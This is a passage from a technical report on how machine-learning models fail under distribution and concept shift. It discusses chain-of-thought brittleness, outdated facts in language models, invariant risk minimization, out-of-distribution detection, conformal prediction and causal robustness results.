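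The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* differ only slightly from the originals. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) examines how larger changes affect chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers trained small models from scratch in an artificial environment, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. They tested them on problems that differed from that data in task, length or format. For a model that had only practised adding three-digit numbers, subtraction would be a new task, six-digit numbers a new length and a differently worded question a new format.

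The models' reasoning failed outside the training distribution. The researchers conclude that a model learns to reproduce reasoning like the examples it saw, and they call this reasoning "a brittle mirage" when questions differ from those examples.

Small models trained on a narrow set of artificial tasks may not represent large ones. A large model is trained on a vast range of tasks, lengths and formats, so a question that would be out of distribution for the small models may resemble its training data. It may also have learned more general methods because its training was varied.

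The physics problems provide some evidence for the objection. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both failed the black hole problem because they used the published formulas for five dimensions without changing them for four. Applying familiar steps where they no longer hold is the kind of failure that the experiment with small models would predict. GPT-6 Astra adapted the equations correctly, so not all language models that reason in steps fail this way.

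In a similar case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten tries it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in steps, spelled the word out and reliably counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, R1 did better because of its reasoning rather than greater familiarity with the question.

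Neither example disproves the claim about distributions, because outsiders don't know everything that these models trained on. The physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* also used known techniques, so a large model might still fail on a problem that needs a method unlike any in its training data. Researchers can control the small models' training data exactly, but that data lacks the variety that may make large models succeed.

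### Answers that changed after training

A model can also be wrong because the right answer changed after training ended, for example when a company appointed a new chief executive or a programming language replaced a command. This is a concept shift, because the question is worded as before but now has a different answer. Nothing in the question shows that the answer has changed.

Errors about facts that have changed since training are more consistent than wrong birthdays. Suppose 1,000 documents in the training text name the same chief executive. The model learns to assign that name a probability near 100%, and it will keep doing so after she resigns. It will give the same wrong name each time it is asked, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. The more often the training text repeated a fact, the more confidently the model will state it when it is out of date.

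A change shortly before training ends can cause the same error. If ten more documents name her successor, the old name still outnumbers the new one by 100 to 1. The model has to use the documents' dates to answer correctly, because the more common name is wrong.

Calibration can get worse even if the model doesn't change. If 5% of the answers to a set of questions change each year, a model that was right 98% of the time when training ended is right only about 88% of the time two years later, but its stated confidence on each question stays the same.

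The theory of hallucination mostly leaves out statements that were true when written but are now outdated. Kalai and colleagues assume that every statement in the training text is valid, which isn't true of outdated documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no separate notion of truth. It defines a fact as any statement the source of the training text could produce, so a model that names a company's former chief executive as the current one isn't hallucinating by that definition.

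The low hallucination rates of some recent models on Jackson and colleagues' benchmark don't show that the models handle changing facts well. The researchers wanted each question to have a single right answer, so they added details where needed, such as a software version number. For example, they added "decided in 2020" to a question about which case had addressed a point of contract law. These details make the grading fair but remove most of the questions whose answers could later change. Fewer than 2% of the questions concern information that first became available in 2025. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model recognises what it never learned, not whether it recognises that something it learned is out of date.

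Language models have one advantage over the climate emulators trained on data in which ocean temperature and carbon dioxide only rose together. Their training text covers many years and describes many changes, so they could learn how long each kind of fact usually lasts, for example that birthdays never change but heads of government do. If a country replaces its leader every four years on average, and the chance of a change is the same at any time, the probability that the leader is still in office two years later is exp(−2/4), or about 61%. A model given today's date and told that its training ended two years ago could therefore answer with the most recent name it learned at roughly 61% confidence, instead of near certainty, though it still could not supply a new leader's name.

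Web search can supply the new name, but only if the model runs a search. Jackson and colleagues note that poorly calibrated models may fail to use their tools when they need them. That risk is especially high with outdated facts, because a model that assigns 99% probability to its answer may not search for a newer one.

A search can also bring in information that was correct only under other conditions. In one of the physics problems, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting values instead of the ones in the question. It didn't make this mistake without web search. An old web page about a company could mislead a model in the same way, since the page may be accurate for the year it was written. The model then has to compare the page's date with the date the question is about, just as a trader testing a language model on past prices has to check what the model could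 have known at the time.

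## Methods meant to prevent or detect the failure

Web search can give a language model newer facts, but it can't help an X-ray classifier or a climate emulator. Researchers have also developed methods for use in any field. Some are meant to train models that keep working when conditions change, and others to warn users that a model may be wrong.

### Training for stable relations

Shortcuts often vary in strength from place to place. In one country 80% of the photographs of cows might show green pasture, and in another 90%, while cows have the same shape in both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a way to use such differences. Developers normally shuffle data from all sources together, which hides the patterns that vary. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources, or "environments", separate. It looks for a representation Φ of the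 input on which one final classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. This problem is hard to solve directly, so in practice they minimise

Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the class scores, and w is a single number that multiplies them. If scaling the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero there, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

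Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model using only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test.

| Training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
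|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, with grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalty works here because no single level of confidence in the colour suits both environments. For the colour, the ideal gap between the two class scores is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in the first environment and log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in the second. For the shape, it is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, in both. But the colour gives a lower ordinary loss, so shape alone gives a lower total loss than colour alone only if the penalty's weight, λ, is above about 20.

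IRM can't reject a shortcut that is equally strong in every environment. In the sea-surface example, S equalled C in every year, so dividing the record into decades would not help, because every pair with a + b = 1 fits each decade perfectly and has a penalty of zero. IRM's formal guarantee covers only linear models and can require more environments than there are input variables, although two were enough for the digits.

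### Comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other methods designed to handle new domains with ordinary training on pooled data. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time for testing and gave every method the same network designs and number of tuning trials, which meant training 45,900 networks. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. When settings were chosen the usual way, average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method.

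The suite included the coloured digits, and the results on them suggest one reason IRM did poorly. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the three choices of test domain. When they chose settings using the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Held-out data from the training domains contain the same link between colour and label, so they probably favoured settings that let the network use colour. Finding settings that made IRM reject this shortcut required information about the new regime.

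Special methods do somewhat better in later comparisons, though IRM does not. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They compared ordinary training with eight newer methods, and also trained networks directly on the new domain to see how much improvement was possible.

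| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions of humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in speech | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which understates them for kitchens and motors. But the third column shows only the best of eight methods in each case, picked after the test results were known, and no method was best in every case. The method that did best on kitchens did worst on motors, where it was also worse than ordinary training, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use.

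*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists accuracies of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best newer method on DomainBed's collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The newer method's gain may come partly from a stronger underlying network. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which better-tuned ordinary training outperformed all recent special methods on DomainBed.

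IRM does much better when researchers design the environments. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used three methods to plant shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. The shortcuts varied in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training on the test data in all nine combinations of method and text type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training on held-out data from the training environments, where the shortcuts still worked. The test was simple, because the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model.

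Earlier studies found little benefit from invariant risk minimization (IRM) when the environments were natural ones, such as genres of text. Natural environments may differ too little in the strength of the shortcut, or in too many other ways. Consistent with this, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that IRM gains more as the environments become more diverse. The practical version of IRM also does not reliably achieve the intended invariance, according to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025). IRM is therefore most dependable when a developer can build environments that expose the shortcut, but a developer who knows the shortcut that well can often remove it from the data directly.

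### Better models and more varied data

The strength of ordinary training suggests that developers could simply build more accurate models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured how far this helps, using more than 3,000 models that ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. They compared each model's accuracy on ordinary held-out data with its accuracy under a shift. The models lay close to a line:

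probit(accuracy under shift) ≈ slope · probit(ordinary accuracy) + constant

The probit function converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. After this conversion, a straight line relating models' accuracy under the old conditions to their accuracy under the new ones had an R² of 0.996 for a second set of ImageNet test pictures and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Larger networks, longer training and more data from the old conditions moved models along the line but not above it.

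With a slope of 0.7 and a constant of zero, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy gets about 82% under the shift, and one with 99% gets about 95%. The ordinary error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the error rate under the shift falls only from about 18% to 5%. Better models make fewer mistakes in the new conditions, but the proportional reduction is smaller than on the ordinary test.

Accuracy on ordinary test data does not always predict accuracy after a shift. On Camelyon17, a tumour-recognition dataset of tissue images, networks with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the R² between ordinary and shifted accuracy was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues made the noise vary in the same directions as the pictures.

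Their theoretical explanation of the line assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. A shift that breaks a shortcut violates this assumption because it affects the feature the model relies on. On the coloured digits, the network that did better in training did far worse in the test. Among Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifiers, the one with the highest held-out score did worst in Indiana. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation negative.

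Training on more varied data can change how accuracy before a shift relates to accuracy after it, which adding more of the same data can't do. Pretraining on ImageNet improved both accuracies. On satellite images, the pretrained networks showed the same relationship as networks without pretraining, but on wildlife photographs from new cameras they showed a different one. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's many viewpoints made the networks less sensitive to camera angle, which hardly matters for satellite images because they are always taken from directly overhead. If they are right, varied data helps when the variety covers the conditions that will change.

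Very large models do well on the usual tests of this kind, possibly because their training data already include similar pictures (*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, 2025). *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites research that found that such contamination is often a cause of their success. Having similar examples in the training data can still make a model useful, as it did for GraphCast in Dubai, but the model's score is then weak evidence of how it will perform in conditions that its training data lack.

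### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also add a detector of unfamiliar inputs without changing the model. The detector computes a score for each input, such as the model's highest class probability or the distance from the input's internal representation to those of the training examples. The developer sets a threshold that, for example, 95% of familiar inputs pass, and the detector flags any input that fails it.

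Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 5% of familiar inputs and 80% of unfamiliar ones, and 100 out of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. It then raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. They trained image networks on four collections and tested them on pictures from six others, grouped by how much they differed from the training pictures. For convolutional networks, scores based on the class outputs did best on fairly similar pictures, while scores based on the geometry of the internal representation did relatively better as the pictures became more different. For vision transformers, the leading scores mostly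 measured how much of the representation is lost when it is rebuilt from its main directions of variation.

The best detector depends on the network and on the size of the shift, which the user doesn't know in advance. The researchers tried to predict a shortlist of good detectors from the geometry of each network, and measured how far detectors fell short of the ideal choice. For a new convolutional network, this shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller for the best detector on the list than for the strongest single detector. That comparison overstates the benefit, because the list contained about 8 of the 22 detectors and the user would still have to choose one. For the most unfamiliar pictures, the shortfall was 2.57 for the strongest single detector, 1.43 for the best detector on a random list of the same length, and 0.50 for the best on the predicted list. For networks trained on ImageNet, the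 predicted list was about as good as a random one.

Like a model's own confidence, these scores depend only on the input and the model, so they can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Detectors can also miss new kinds of input that resemble familiar ones. For example, a detector based on distance from the centres of the known categories would have treated Su and colleagues' unfamiliar subtypes as ordinary.

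### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier:

1. Collect n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. Give each example a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
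4. For a new input, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every answer that the model assigns a probability of at least 30%. A large set indicates high uncertainty in the prediction.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new case and the 99 old ones are equally likely to have come in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are then large.

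A change of regime breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction relies on. Suppose a two-class model gives every answer at 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. The threshold is 0.05, so each prediction set contains only the model's top answer. If the correct labels then swap, each set still contains one answer, but that answer is right only 5% of the time.

Fresh labels restore the guarantee, but only on average. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could reach 90% coverage by covering the 90% of cases it has memorised and failing on all the others. They divide the fresh labels into two parts and use the first to train a small "audit" model that predicts whether the old model's answer is right. In a two-class problem, if the old model chooses A and the audit model gives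 it a 70% chance of being right, the method assigns 70% to A and 30% to B. They use the second part of the labels to set the threshold for these new probabilities.

A more demanding version guarantees coverage separately for the cases the audit model labels reliable and those it labels unreliable. Its guarantee for the truly unreliable cases weakens when the audit model mislabels cases. If the unreliable cases make up 10% of the total and the audit model mislabels 1% of all cases, the guaranteed coverage for the unreliable ones falls from 90% to 79%.

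Zhou and colleagues tested the method with between 200 and 5,000 fresh labels. One test used Camelyon17 images, 90% from the old model's hospital and 10% from another. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, because all of them used fresh labels. Ordinary conformal prediction covered too few of the unreliable cases, and retraining the old model gave needlessly large prediction sets. The audited versions covered more of the unreliable cases with sets not much larger than the ordinary ones. With a few hundred or more fresh labels, a user can therefore better tell which answers to doubt, until conditions change again.

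### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that no method can make a model robust to a wide enough range of shifts without causal knowledge. The theorem applies to any decision-making agent, including a classifier that chooses labels. An agent's regret is how far its average result falls short of the best achievable one. If regret is low under a wide enough range of shifts, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. This model is exact when regret is zero, and its possible error grows in proportion to regret while regret is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under all these shifts.

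"Learned" means one could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent must guess whether gene B is active in a cell. An experimenter switches gene A on with probability p and otherwise switches B off. If B is active in a share q of the cells with A on, it is active in a share p · q of all cells, and the best guess changes from "inactive" to "active" when p · q passes 50%. If the agent's guess changes at p = 62.5%, q must be 80%. The proof uses many such mixtures to work out the whole causal structure.

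The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent copes with all mixtures of simple interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe.
- Its decisions don't affect the variables on which its success depends. This excludes an investor whose trades move prices.
- The best decision changes under at least some shifts.
- The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely balanced exceptions.

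In the proof, the agent also knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because coping with an unknown shift is at least as hard. A model that has to handle only a few kinds of shift may need much less causal knowledge.

The theorem implies that a model can't be robust to all these shifts unless its training data and the developer's assumptions together determine the causal structure. Data from undisturbed cells don't determine it for the three gene circuits described earlier. Training in many environments rewards a network for learning causes, but it can't supply information missing from the data.

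### What each method requires

The methods in this section and the remedies from the individual cases differ mainly in what the developer has to supply.

| Requirement | Methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of structure | Physical equations in hybrid climate models, restricted inputs for orbits | Somebody has to know the relevant laws already |
| Data from several regimes | IRM, pretraining on varied data | The data must vary in the respect that will change |
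| Data from interventions | Silencing genes, simulating artificial oceans | Some experiments are impossible, and simulators have errors of their own |
| Labels from the new regime | Resetting thresholds, conformal prediction with fresh labels | Labels arrive only after the change and can become outdated |

Ensembles and many detectors of unfamiliar inputs require none of these, so developers can add them to almost any model. These methods can give a user a reason to doubt an answer, but they can't correct it.
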